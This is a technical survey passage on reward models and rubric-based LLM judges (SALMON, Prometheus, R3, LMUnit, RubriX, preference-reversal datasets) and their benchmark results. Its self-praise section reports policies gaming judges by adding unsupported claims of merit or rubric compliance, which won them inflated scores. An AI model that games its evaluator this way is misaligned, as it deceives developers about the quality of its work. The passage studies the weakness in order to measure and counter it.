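Replacing SALMON's safety principles with helpfulness principles, without retraining, raises its accuracy on the helpfulness pairs by 12.9 points and lowers its accuracy on the harmlessness pairs by 7.1. For LLaMA-2-Chat, Meta used a helpfulness reward model, which scored 72.0 on the helpfulness pairs, and a separate safety reward model, which scored 74.7 on the harmlessness pairs. With a single model, SALMON matches the helpfulness model's score and comes within 3.5 points of the safety model's.

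Even with the right principles, the model scores only 0.3 points higher than the plain model on helpfulness and 0.9 points higher on harmlessness. Changing the principles mainly makes the model worse at the task they don't describe. That is some evidence that it follows the text, but a developer who wanted one all-round scorer would have done about as well without principles.

The reward model's skill at judging harmlessness also seems to come mostly from the human comparisons. The labelling model scored only 54.3 when asked directly about harmlessness, so its labels can't have taught the reward model much about it. The plain model scored 70.3 before it was trained on any of those labels. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their labelling model also sometimes struggled to recognise the more helpful response.

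The preliminary training also seems to limit how much the principles can change the score. SteamSHP-XL, a reward model trained on the Stanford data and on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, scored 34.2 on harmlessness. This suggests that the more harmful response in these pairs often looks like the more helpful one. A model that judged purely by helpfulness should score below 50, but SALMON under helpful principles still scores 64.1. SALMON probably retains some of the preference for safe responses that it learned from Anthropic's data, whatever principles it is given.

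Sun and colleagues illustrate the effect with hand-picked examples. They sampled 64 responses to a request for a hacking forum on the dark web and used the reward model to select the best one under different principles. With helpful principles, the selected response was a refusal that also recommended legitimate sites for learning about cybersecurity. With harmlessness principles, it was a refusal that offered little beyond a suggestion to find reputable sources. With honesty principles, it was one that began by explaining that the assistant could not search the dark web.

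### The self-praise test

While training policies, Sun and colleagues noticed that responses often ended with self-praise, which disrupted the reward model's scoring. They built a test from the helpfulness pairs by adding fixed text that includes the claim "It is helpful, natural, accurate, and safe." They presumably added it to the worse response in each pair, since accuracy far below 50% would be hard to explain otherwise.

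Under helpful principles, the reward model's accuracy falls from 72.1 to 17.3, while the plain model's falls only to 56.3, so training on principles made the reward model much easier to fool. One likely cause is the labelling model, whose accuracy was almost as low, at 20.0 and 19.1, and which may have passed the weakness on through its labels. Another is that the added text claims qualities that the principles ask for, and a model that has learned to look for signs of accuracy may accept the word "accurate" as one. The tests can't separate the two explanations.

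With the principle that the AI should avoid commenting on its own response, accuracy rises to 89.8. The same principle lowers accuracy only slightly, to 69.8, on the ordinary helpfulness pairs, which contain no self-praise.

The 89.8% accuracy is 20 points higher than the model's accuracy on the same pairs without the added text. The model must therefore be penalizing the self-praise, because a principle that only cancelled its effect would have returned accuracy to about 70%. The penalty helps here because the praise marks the worse response, and a filter that rejected any response containing the added text would score 100%. A fairer test would also add the praise to the better response, where the same penalty could lead the model to choose the worse one.

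When training a policy, a developer may want this penalty, because it teaches the policy to stop praising itself. Sun and colleagues added a principle of this kind while training Dromedary-2, but they had to notice the self-praise before they could write a principle against it.

Judges that grade against rubrics have since shown the same weakness. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on science questions with the open model Qwen3-32B as the judge. By step 600 of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the policy's responses for referring to the rubric or describing their own merits. One response included claims that it was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric's criteria, and the judge gave it full marks. When the researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged responses with an instruction to give no credit for such claims alone,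 the policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

The average score of a second policy, prepared differently before reinforcement learning, fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. The search had flagged just 1.7% of this policy's responses, so regrading could hardly have changed its average, and the small drop is little evidence that the instruction doesn't affect the scores of honest responses. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites another case, in which He and colleagues saw policies write long self-evaluations to fool the judge and proposed extra rubric criteria to counter them.

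### New principles

The principle against self-comment is not one of the ten that Sun and colleagues used to build their training data, and none of the ten mentions self-praise. The 89.8 is therefore evidence that the reward model can apply a principle it has never seen. Sun and colleagues say it learned to understand prohibitions from the negated principles. This is plausible, but they did not test a version trained without negation, and the direct tests don't include any of the negated principles.

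The paper's claim that the model can follow arbitrary principles also rests on narrow evidence, since it tested only one new prohibition against one piece of added text. The training data had only ten principles and their opposites, nearly all of them broad. Yu and colleagues later defined the task more strictly, requiring a principle-following reward model to generalize to unseen principles at different levels of detail.

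Outsiders could run some of the missing tests by trying new principles on the reward model. Its adapter, a set of additional weights that a user loads on top of LLaMA-2-70b, is on Hugging Face as *salmon-rm-70b-qlora-delta-v0*, although the page's description is empty. The first author's Hugging Face profile lists the adapter with a date of October 13, 2023, but no dataset under SALMON's name. Without the original labels, researchers can't easily check how often each principle determined a label, or how many labels are wrong because the negated principles are imperfect opposites.

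## Evaluator models that grade against a written score rubric

SALMON's reward model learned from ten broad principles and their opposites. In another line of work, which also began in 2023, researchers trained models on about a thousand detailed rubrics. Each rubric names one quality and describes what a response must do to earn each score from 1 to 5. The model reads an instruction, a response, the rubric and sometimes a reference answer that deserves a 5. It writes a few sentences of feedback and then gives a score. Researchers mainly wanted these models to replace GPT-4 as a grader in tests of other language models, but the scores can also serve as rewards.

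### Prometheus

By 2023 many researchers used GPT-4 to grade long answers. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, objected that outsiders can't inspect it and that OpenAI can change it at any time. It was also expensive, since grading four models on 1,000 test items could cost over $2,000. But in their first experiments, even the largest open model, with 70 billion parameters, applied custom rubrics poorly.

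GPT-4 wrote nearly all of the training data. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics by hand, then showed GPT-4 four at a time and had it propose new ones and paraphrase them until there were 1,000. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions that suited it, since a rubric about whether a response is formal enough to send to a boss makes little sense for a maths problem. For each instruction, it wrote five responses, one for each score, with feedback explaining the score, and a second 5-point response to serve as the reference answer.

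The Feedback Collection has 20,000 instructions and 100,000 responses, with exactly 20,000 responses at each score so that a model gains nothing by favouring one score. The researchers also tried to keep length uniform across the scores so that a model couldn't learn to reward length.

Each score is the one the researchers asked GPT-4 to write a response for, so a response meant to be a 2 keeps that label even if its quality is closer to a 3. Such mismatches seem fairly common. When GPT-4 graded a test set built in the same way, its grades had a Pearson correlation of only 0.74 with the intended scores (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none).

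Kim and colleagues built Prometheus by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-2-Chat, in sizes of 7 and 13 billion parameters, to write feedback before giving a score. They compared the 13-billion model with crowd workers, who graded responses to 45 test items, each with its own rubric. Prometheus's scores had a correlation of 0.897 with the workers' scores, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5. With only 45 items, the 95% confidence interval around 0.897 is about 0.82 to 0.94, so the lead over GPT-4 could be due to chance. The items also excluded coding and mathematics, where the researchers acknowledge that GPT-4 is hard to beat. The workers preferred Prometheus's feedback to GPT-4's 58.6% of the time. Their main reason for rejecting feedback was that it was too general in GPT-4's case and too critical in Prometheus's.

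Prometheus did less well in larger tests against GPT-4's grades. The researchers built Feedback Bench in the same way as the training data, with responses that GPT-4 wrote to match intended scores. Prometheus's scores correlated with the intended ones at 0.86, even for new rubrics. The researchers also wrote rubrics by hand for Vicuna Bench and MT Bench, two sets of 80 chat prompts. On ordinary chatbot responses to these prompts, Prometheus's scores correlated with GPT-4's at only 0.47. When GPT-4 graded the same responses again, its new scores correlated with its original ones at 0.93 and 0.95.

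### What the rubric added

The researchers retrained the 7-billion-parameter model several times, each time leaving out one part of the data. The table gives the correlation between each version's scores and GPT-4's.

| Training data | Feedback Bench, familiar rubrics | Feedback Bench, new rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| No rubric | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.355 |
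| No written feedback | 0.668 | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| No reference answer | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.349 |

The model without a rubric serves as a control that cannot see the principle, and it loses only 0.023 on familiar rubrics. The design of the Feedback Collection makes this small loss possible. Each instruction has a single rubric, which GPT-4 was given when it wrote the instruction, so the criterion can often be inferred from the instruction. It is even easier to infer from the reference answer, which GPT-4 wrote to earn a 5 under that rubric. No response appears under two rubrics that would give it different scores, so the data contains no preference reversals. SALMON's negated principles put much more pressure on a model to use the principle's text.

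The rubric matters more when it is new to Prometheus. On Vicuna Bench, removing the rubric reduces performance about as much as removing the reference answer, so some of what Prometheus learned from rubrics carried over to unfamiliar ones.

Relying on reference answers is inconvenient for a developer who wants a reward model. The developer needs a reference answer for every training prompt and may have to replace them all when the rubric changes, because an answer that scores 5 for brevity may score 2 for thoroughness.

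Kim and colleagues tested Prometheus without reference answers on pairs of responses that people had compared. The model graded each response separately. Because a five-point scale produces many ties, the researchers resampled tied grades until they differed. On HHH Alignment, a set of 221 pairs about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the 13-billion-parameter model picked the preferred response 79.2% of the time. Llama-2-Chat, from which it was fine-tuned, scored 73.8%, and GPT-4 scored 88.7%. The researchers left it to others to train a policy with these scores.

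### Prometheus 2 and merged weights

In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) aimed to build one model that could both grade a single response and choose the better of two. They built their paired data from the Feedback Collection, which has 20,000 instructions with five responses each. Each instruction gave ten pairs, for a total of 200,000. The intended scores already determined which response in each pair was better, so GPT-4 only had to write new feedback comparing the two. For these pairs, the model's input includes a description of the quality to judge but no descriptions of the individual scores.

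Training one model on both kinds of data didn't work well. The researchers instead trained two copies of the same model, one on grading and one on pairs, and combined their weights. In the simplest version, each weight in the final model is

θ = α · θ_grading + (1 − α) · θ_pairs

With α = 0.5, this is a plain average. The released models use a variant that first randomly discards some of the changes training made to each copy and scales up the rest. The following results are for Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from Mistral.

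| Training | Grading: correlation with GPT-4 | Pairs: agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Grading only | 0.625 | 64.40% |
| Pairs only | – | 75.36% |
| Both together | 0.595 | 75.29% |
| Merged weights | 0.670 | 79.15% |

Averaging several models often helps because their errors differ. To test whether this alone explained the benefit of merging a grader with a model trained on pairs, Kim and colleagues merged two graders trained from different random seeds, then did the same with two models trained on pairs. Neither merge helped, so the benefit seems to come from combining the two tasks, though they don't fully explain why.

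FLASK is a test with human grades for skills such as logical thinking. The larger Prometheus 2 model's scores had a correlation of 0.555 with those grades, compared with 0.449 for the first Prometheus and 0.679 for GPT-4. Training Prometheus 2 took about 800 GPU-hours on NVIDIA A100 chips.

These gains also depended on the reference answer. Without it, Prometheus 2's figure on FLASK fell from 0.555 to 0.411, hardly better than the 0.377 of Mixtral with no special training. It kept more of its lead on BiGGen Bench, where each test item has its own rubric, with 0.424 against Mixtral's 0.320. The model is also limited to its two formats. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it can't use a ten-point scale or a checklist, as proprietary models can when the prompt describes one.

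Both versions of Prometheus are now outdated. The table compares the smaller Prometheus 2 with Qwen3, a family of open models that Alibaba released in 2025, and with R3, a rubric-following judge built on Qwen3. The RM-Bench and RewardBench columns show the percentage of pairs judged correctly, and the last column shows Kendall's tau, a correlation based on rank order.

| Model | RM-Bench | RewardBench | Feedback Bench |
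|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2, 7B | 55.0 | 71.6 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0 | 81.8 | 0.67 |
| R3, from Qwen3-4B | 80.6 | 87.5 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.5 | 88.7 | 0.67 |
| R3, from Qwen3-14B | 84.0 | 89.6 | 0.72 |

A general 4-billion-parameter model with no training as a judge easily beats Prometheus 2, except on the test built like Prometheus's training data. Most of the progress since 2024 has come from better base models. R3's training adds 6.6 points on RM-Bench for the small model and 2.5 for the larger one.

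### R3 and its rubrics

Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) designed *R3* so that it would not be limited to two formats. It can grade a response from 1 to 5, choose the better of two responses, or give a true-or-false verdict, for example on whether an answer is correct.

Most of its material came from existing datasets. The researchers gathered over 4 million examples from 45 sources, grouped similar ones together for variety, and sampled 20,000. For responses scored from 1 to 5, they kept the dataset's own rubric if it had one. Otherwise, they used GPT-4.1 mini to write a description of each score based on the annotators' criterion, such as helpfulness.

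For pairs of responses, the paper uses three stock phrasings, such as "Response 1 is the preferred choice over Response 2." These explain what the verdict means but give no criterion for reaching it, so any criterion has to come from the task description. In one of the paper's examples, that description asks about factual accuracy.

DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, wrote out its reasoning and a verdict for every example. Anugraha and colleagues kept the 13,772 examples where the verdict matched the dataset's label. For a smaller version, they also dropped the examples that Qwen3-4B got right in all five attempts, which left 3,949.

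Filtering by agreement removes wrong labels, but it probably also removes criteria that DeepSeek-R1 applies badly, which are the ones a judge most needs to practice. Responses graded from 1 to 5, the only ones with a full rubric, fell from 27.5% of R3's training data to 16%. Some of that drop must come from the scale itself, since matching one of five grades is harder than matching one of two. Pairs, whose rubrics contain no criteria to follow, rose from 67.5% to 78%.

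This makes one of the paper's experiments hard to interpret. Without rubrics, R3's accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 83.5% to 76.3%. RM-Bench consists of pairs, and R3's template for pairs includes only the stock phrasing, so the 7.2-point drop can't be explained by a missing criterion. Rubrics may have made the graded examples more informative during training, or the fixed format may have helped by itself. Leaving out the written reasoning lowered accuracy more, to 71.2%.

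Training R3 required only four A800 chips, and a lighter version trains only a small set of added weights. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R3's choices between responses improved from 15.7 to 23.5 on WildBench, a set of real user requests. Using a 49-billion-parameter NVIDIA reward model instead raised the Llama model's score to 23.3. This is a good result for a 14-billion-parameter judge, though it shows only that R3 recognises generally better responses. A successor, *mR3* (2025), extends the method to 72 languages and finds that English still works best for the instructions and the reasoning.

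### Scoring without writing

R3's training examples average more than 700 words of output per verdict, and generating that much text would be slow in reinforcement learning. In two other systems, the judge applies a rubric without writing anything.

Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues (2024), in *LMUnit*, borrow the idea of a unit test from software, where programmers write many small checks that each examine one behaviour. Their tests are criteria in plain language, and the model scores a response on one test at a time. It reads off the probability of each possible score and takes the average:

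score = Σ k · P(k)

Suppose the model gives one response probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for the scores 3, 4 and 5, and gives another response 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. A judge that outputs only its most likely score would give both a 4. The probability-weighted averages are 4.1 and 4.3, so the second response gets a higher reward, and GRPO can learn from the difference.

Training combines three losses. The first teaches the model to reproduce example scores and explanations. The second is the squared difference between the average score and the labelled rating, and the third is the Bradley–Terry loss on the average scores of two responses. The second loss ties the scores to the rating scale, which the Bradley–Terry loss alone would not do.

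Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained their evaluator on 50,000 pairs with ratings from NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, 10,000 examples from Prometheus's data, and about 24,000 synthetic examples or pairs. A language model made the synthetic data by writing tests for each prompt and then responses that passed them to varying degrees. This data helped most. Adding the part with rubrics raised the average over six benchmarks from 77.9 to 81.5, whereas the choice of losses changed the 70-billion-parameter model's average by less than a point.

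That model correlates with reference grades at 0.72 on FLASK and 0.68 on BiGGen Bench, compared with 0.69 and 0.65 for GPT-4o and 0.54 and 0.52 for the larger Prometheus 2. However, the researchers estimate that all their training experiments took 40,000 GPU-hours on H100 chips, 50 times the figure for Prometheus 2, which used slower chips.

When LMUnit wrote an explanation before its score, its average on three benchmarks fell from 77.1 to 70.0. Further training on explanations that led to correct scores recovered only 1.1 points. This is surprising because Prometheus and R3 both got much worse without their written reasoning. Writing an explanation may commit the model to a single number. After it has written that a response "mostly" passes, it may put nearly all the probability on 4, so the probability-weighted score loses the fine distinctions that made it useful.

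Splitting quality into several tests didn't improve accuracy on its own. On RewardBench, one broad question gave 91.6% accuracy, and eight general tests with equal weights gave 90.5%. Tuning the weights raised the eight-test accuracy to 93.5%, but the tuning used half of RewardBench.

Paramasivam and Rajkumar (2026), in *RubriX*, build a judge that cannot generate text. It uses Qwen3-8B to turn the conversation, response and criterion together into one vector, and each level of the rubric into its own vector. A level's score is 100 times the cosine between its vector and the combined one, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the cosines for two levels are 0.52 and 0.50, the scores differ by 2, and the first level is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the second.

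Ordinary classification training would treat a 1 and a 3 as equally wrong when the right answer is 4. RubriX therefore adds a second loss, the ranked probability score, which compares cumulative probabilities. On a five-level rubric where the right answer is 4, this loss is 0.25 if all the probability is on level 3 and 0.75 if it is all on level 1.

The vectors for the levels don't depend on the response, so the developer can compute them once and store them. Sparrow's reward model stored the conversation instead. With stored levels, RubriX takes about 28 milliseconds per judgement, whether a level has 10 tokens or 3,000. A Qwen3-8B judge that reads the five levels each time slows from 32 to 516 milliseconds over the same range. The 512 scores in the training step discussed earlier would take RubriX about 14 seconds one after another. However, the model never reads a level description alongside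 the response, so it can match a level that depends on a small detail only if the response's vector preserves that detail.

Training RubriX took 2.8 hours on a single H100, with 34,261 examples covering 2,284 criteria. Nearly two-thirds of the examples came from the Feedback Collection, Prometheus's dataset. On criteria left out of training, RubriX chose the right level 75.4% of the time. Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option, did so 57.1% of the time, and Qwen3-8B 49.8%.

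But 74% of those test judgements also came from the Feedback Collection, where the label is the score GPT-4 aimed for. Jev was more accurate than RubriX on six of eight sets of human labels. Its lead was small on most of the six but reached 11.6 points on news summaries and 14.1 on checklists for legal answers. Much of RubriX's advantage on the first test therefore seems to come from familiarity with the kind of data, and its speed is a better reason to use it than its accuracy.

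### Reversing the scale

In nearly every rubric so far, 5 is the best score, so a judge could partly ignore the descriptions and tend to give good responses high numbers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), a separate group at Soongsil University in South Korea, tested for this in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* They reversed the scale, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", and kept the criteria the same. They then converted each reversed score s back to 6 − s, so a judge that follows the descriptions should give the same score both ways.

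Language models don't always repeat their own scores, even at settings meant to remove randomness. Each judge therefore also graded everything a second time on the normal scale. The measure of bias is

deficit = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between a normal and a reversed run

On SummEval, a set of news summaries, Google's Gemma-4-31B gave the same score in 97.7% of cases when it scored them again on the normal scale and in 80.8% when the scale was reversed, a deficit of 16.9 points. OpenAI's gpt-5.4 would have looked equally sound on the reversed scale alone, with 81.9% agreement. But it gave the same score in only 86.2% of cases when it repeated the normal scale, so its deficit was about 4 points.

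Kim and colleagues tested seven judges on five benchmarks. The deficit was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations and exactly zero in the other. In 30 it exceeded the 2 points they allowed for ordinary noise, and in 25 of those the whole confidence interval was above zero. GPT-4o-mini had the largest deficit on SummEval, at 24.9 points. Gemma had the largest overall, at 33.3 points on MT-Bench, which uses a ten-point scale. A larger model doesn't necessarily have a smaller deficit, since Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters did worse than the 27-billion version on four of the five benchmarks.

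Most judges were steadiest when they could check a response against a source, such as when deciding whether a summary contradicts its article. Their judgments of coherence and relevance were less stable. The researchers suggest that a judge without an external reference has to come up with its own standard, but they note that safety judgments were also among the worst affected, even though the criteria for safety are fairly explicit.

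These figures count a one-point error the same as a complete misreading of the scale, though small errors are probably much more common. On BiGGen Bench, five of the seven judges ranked the four tested systems in the same order on both scales. In reinforcement learning, GRPO cancels a bias that raises every score by the same amount, but a bias that affects some responses more than others would distort the reward. The audit doesn't separate the two.

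The proposed remedy is to grade on both scales and average the results. Suppose a response deserves a 4, and the judge adds half a point to every score. On the normal scale, the judge gives 4.5. On the reversed scale, the correct score is 2 and the judge gives 2.5, which converts back to 3.5. The average is 4. As with SALMON's swapping of responses, the errors cancel only if they are equally large in both directions.

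Averaging scores from the normal and reversed scales improved agreement with human grades in 13 of 14 cases, and accuracy on pairs in 17 of 21. But two runs on the same scale would also reduce noise and break ties. Across 20 combinations of four open models and five benchmarks, mixing the scales never clearly beat both two normal runs and two reversed runs. For Gemma on RewardBench, it was 2.8 points better than two normal runs but only 0.2 better than two reversed ones, so most of the gain came from using the reversed scale. On SummEval, mixing made Gemma slightly worse than two normal runs. Mixing takes twice the computation of a single run and makes the result depend less on an arbitrary choice of scale, but it doesn't reliably make the judge more accurate.

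All seven judges in the audit were general-purpose models following a prompt. Prometheus may well be more vulnerable, since every rubric in its training data assigns a 5 to the best response. RubriX should be immune if the descriptions contain no numbers, because it compares the response with each description separately and the developer adds the numbers afterwards.

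## Training pairs whose preferred answer changes with the principle

A reward model can be accurate without using the principle if the same response wins under nearly every principle. Pitis and colleagues tested Prometheus 2 on Preference Bench, a test set built like its training data, and found that it picked the better response 95.0% of the time without the criterion and 95.1% with it.

Preference reversals avoid this problem. In a reversal, response A is better under one principle and response B is better under another.

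### Why ignoring the principle gives exactly 50%

Suppose A is better under principle p and B is better under principle q. A principle-blind model gives each response a single score, so its margin is the same under both principles:

m = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The model picks A if m is positive and B if m is negative. A is right only under p and B only under q, so either way the model gets one of the two comparisons right, and its accuracy is exactly 50%, however good its general judgement is. If m is zero, it has to guess, and its expected accuracy is again 50%.

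A dataset in which only a few pairs reverse is not a good test of whether a reward model uses the principle. Suppose a share f of the pairs reverse and the rest have the same winner under both principles. A model that ignores the principle can still pick the right winner in every pair that doesn't reverse, and it gets each reversed pair right under one of the two principles. It then scores 1 − f/2, which is 95% if 10% of the pairs reverse.

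Training on reversals, pairs whose preferred answer changes with the principle, works like negating half of the principles in SALMON. A reward model that ignores the principle gives the two answers the same score margin, m, under both principles, so its loss is lowest at m = 0. A margin of 2 in either direction raises its average Bradley–Terry loss on a reversal from 0.69 to 1.13.

### Building reasonable reversals

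Pitis and colleagues wanted reversals in which sensible people might hold either principle. For their Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) dataset, they took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and rated answers, and removed those with an explicitly correct answer, which left 42,000 prompts.

For each prompt, the researchers drew seven categories of criteria from a list of 40, which included humor, legal compliance and scientific rigor. To keep the data varied, they dropped whichever of the seven GPT-4 Turbo had chosen most often. GPT-4 Turbo then picked two of the remaining six, wrote a specific criterion for each, and wrote two responses, each meant to be preferred under a different criterion. The researchers asked for unrelated criteria instead of opposites, so a criterion about conciseness should not be paired with one about detail. Both responses also had to be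 good enough for a real assistant to give.

GPT-4 Turbo next checked its own proposals, with instructions to reject any doubtful ones, and about 32,000 pairs passed. For each criterion, it then wrote a scenario of at most 100 words that implies the criterion without stating it. After another check, the researchers kept a prompt only if both its scenarios passed. This left 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing, with no prompts in common. The dataset is public, and *MiCRo* (2025), a method for learning several reward functions from ordinary preference labels, uses it as training data.

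One prompt is a request for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. In scenario A, a high school student is writing for a nutrition class. Criterion A requires verified nutritional facts and historical data, and response A covers vitamin C, dietary fiber and the invention of Hawaiian pizza in Canada in the 1960s. In scenario B, a student is preparing for a business studies competition. Criterion B requires discussion of the economic impact on the food industry, and response B covers sales, customer demand and supply chains.

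To check the labels, the researchers judged 100 comparisons from each version without seeing how they were labeled. They agreed with the labels on 97% of the criteria comparisons and 95% of the scenario comparisons. The sample was small and the researchers knew what the dataset was for, but the confidence intervals for agreement were above 90% in both versions.

### What the training changed

Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned a public 7-billion-parameter reward model, built on Mistral-7B, for one pass through about 34,000 examples. About 20,000 came from RPR, split evenly between criteria and scenarios. The rest were ordinary UltraFeedback comparisons with a generic context, such as "Overall quality" or "N/A", which presumably helps the model still score general quality well when nobody supplies a specific principle.

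Each version used only one randomly chosen context from each RPR pair. A model that doesn't see the context could therefore fit the training labels by memorising them, which it couldn't do if every pair appeared under both contexts. Memorising wouldn't help on new pairs, though, because the context was chosen at random, so nothing in the prompt or the responses predicts the label.

The table shows accuracy on the RPR test pairs, in percent.

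| Judge | Criteria | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, 7B | 86.7 | 74.9 |
| Fine-tuned model, 7B | 98.5 | 96.2 |
| Prometheus 2, 7B | 79.9 | 67.5 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 92.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1 | 74.8 |

Without any context, the fine-tuned model scored 51.1% and the other models scored between 49.4% and 52.3%. The scores probably vary slightly around 50% because the researchers tested each pair under only one of its two contexts.

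The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo is less impressive than it looks because GPT-4 Turbo had to give each response a whole number from 1 to 10 without reasoning first, and the researchers broke ties at random. Ties on a fifth of the criteria pairs and half of the scenario pairs would produce its results even if it were right on every other pair. The comparison with the base model is fairer because both models give fine-grained scores. The trained model beats the base model by 11.8 points on criteria and 21.3 on scenarios. The same training raised a reward model with only 2 billion parameters, built on Google's Gemma, from 76.1% to 96.8% on criteria.

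The training did little harm to the model's accuracy when it was given no context. This accuracy rose from 81.8% to 83.8% on RewardBench and fell from 77.6% to 77.2% on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' answers.

Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that RPR is rather "easy" once a model reads the context, because they designed it to avoid ambiguous cases. In the pizza example, counting the words each response shares with the criterion would probably be enough to pick the right one. The scenarios are meant to be harder, but the one about the nutrition class explicitly mentions nutritional information and historical context.

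The data is also a poor match for reinforcement learning. In RPR, one response addresses the criterion and the other addresses something else. When a policy writes eight responses to one prompt, they may all address the criterion about equally well, or all miss it, and the reward model still has to rank them. An accuracy of 98.5% on RPR doesn't show that a model can make those finer distinctions. The researchers list other limits: the data is synthetic, mostly English, and restricted to single-turn conversations. Testing a principle such as "don't repeat advice the user has already rejected" requires a longer conversation.

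### Nonsense and inverted criteria

Pitis and colleagues added two criteria to existing comparisons to test whether models would follow a principle that conflicts with their usual preferences. Under the nonsense criterion, the response should make no sense and the rating should be random, so accuracy against the original labels should fall to 50%. Under the inverted criterion, responses should be examples of how an assistant should not respond, and poor responses should get higher ratings. A model that follows this criterion should usually pick the response that the original label marks as worse, so lower accuracy is better.

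| Judge | Arena, no criterion | Arena, nonsense | Arena, inverted | Preference Bench, no criterion | Preference Bench, nonsense | Preference Bench, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 7B | 77.6 | 66.7 | 64.8 | 89.4 | 80.8 | 50.5 |
| Fine-tuned model, 7B | 77.2 | 53.5 | 51.8 | 91.3 | 54.2 | 29.3 |
| Prometheus 2, 7B | 70.6 | 68.5 | 61.8 | 95.0 | 87.6 | 71.1 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8B | 72.7 | 54.3 | 69.8 | 88.3 | 73.8 | 86.5 |
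| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 77.8 | 45.2 | 35.2 | 91.6 | 28.9 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 85.4 | 49.3 | 30.9 |

The smaller Llama model hardly reacted to the inverted criterion, which lowered its accuracy on Preference Bench only from 88.3% to 86.5%. Although Prometheus 2 was trained on criteria, it still chose the better response 71.1% of the time when prompted to choose the worse one.

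Reversal training only partly solved the problem. If the fine-tuned model had reversed every choice it makes without a criterion, it would have scored 8.7% on Preference Bench and 22.8% on the Arena comparisons. It scored 29.3% and 51.8%. On the Arena comparisons, it stopped preferring the better response but didn't start preferring the worse one. One likely reason is that both responses in an RPR pair are good, so the model never learned to reward a bad one. Few developers need a model to reward bad responses, but many may want a principle to outweigh some of its usual preferences, and the test suggests that this won't always work.

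The nonsense results are harder to interpret because the criterion contains two different instructions. A judge that gives random ratings should score 50%, while one that looks for the less sensible response should score below 50%. The larger Llama model's 28.9% on Preference Bench may therefore not be a failure. GPT-4 Turbo could also have reached its near-perfect 49.3% by giving both sensible responses the lowest rating, which leaves the choice to the random tie-break.

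Inverting the criterion also changes which responses should get high numbers. Kim and colleagues found that reversing a rating scale can change a judge's scores even when the criteria stay the same, so some of the failures may come from the reversed numbering rather than the criterion's meaning.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) used yes-or-no criteria from HealthBench instead of rating scales. They had a language model reverse the meaning of 1,000 criteria and kept the conversations and responses the same, so the judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, should have changed its verdict every time. It did so for only 16.8% of responses written by a Gemma model and 32.2% of those by a Llama model.

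Ignoring the criterion can't be the only explanation. In a second experiment, Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion and replaced a response written to meet it with one written to violate it. The judge's verdict changed as expected in only 37.7% of 493 cases. This small judge may therefore be poor at matching responses to medical criteria in general. Some of the reversed criteria and responses may also be faulty, since a 7-billion-parameter model wrote them, although the researchers checked them by hand.

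### Several system messages for one prompt

*Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) introduced a larger set of reversals at about the same time as RPR. Its principles are system messages, which are instructions a developer places before a conversation to control how an assistant behaves. Each message combines preferences about style, the reader's background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. For a question about comparing two strings in Python, one message describes a mentor whose students know basic programming and want to see several ways to solve a problem.

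The Multifaceted Collection has 65,653 prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote three system messages and a response for each message. To make a preference pair, the researchers chose one message, marked its response as better, and took one of the other two responses as the worse one. Choosing the worse response's message instead would reverse the label.

Nobody checked whether the rejected response was worse under the chosen message. It might not be, because two messages can ask for similar things and a response can follow its own message poorly. Human annotators judged that 23.7% of the model answers in Multifaceted Bench, a test set that Lee and colleagues made in a similar way, followed the user's prompt but not the system message. The training labels probably contain similar errors. RPR has fewer pairs, but they were filtered for a clear winner under each context.

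Because the two datasets come from different groups, Pitis and colleagues could test whether training on one helps with the other. They fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter reward model on several mixtures and again measured accuracy in percent.

| Training data | RPR criteria | RPR scenarios | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 86.7 | 74.9 | 67.9 |
| Prometheus 2's pairs | 90.8 | 79.8 | 64.1 |
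| Prometheus 2's pairs, Multifaceted Collection, UltraFeedback | 93.1 | 86.1 | 84.7 |
| RPR, UltraFeedback | 98.5 | 96.2 | 78.7 |

Training on 40,000 of Prometheus 2's pairs, which include no reversals, improved the results on RPR by only 4 or 5 points and made the model worse on Multifaceted Bench. The same-sized mixture with the Multifaceted Collection, which contained no RPR data, raised accuracy on RPR scenarios by 11.2 points over the base model. Training on RPR raised accuracy on Multifaceted Bench by 10.8 points. These results are the best evidence that reversals teach something general about using a context, although the mixtures also differ in the length and style of their contexts.

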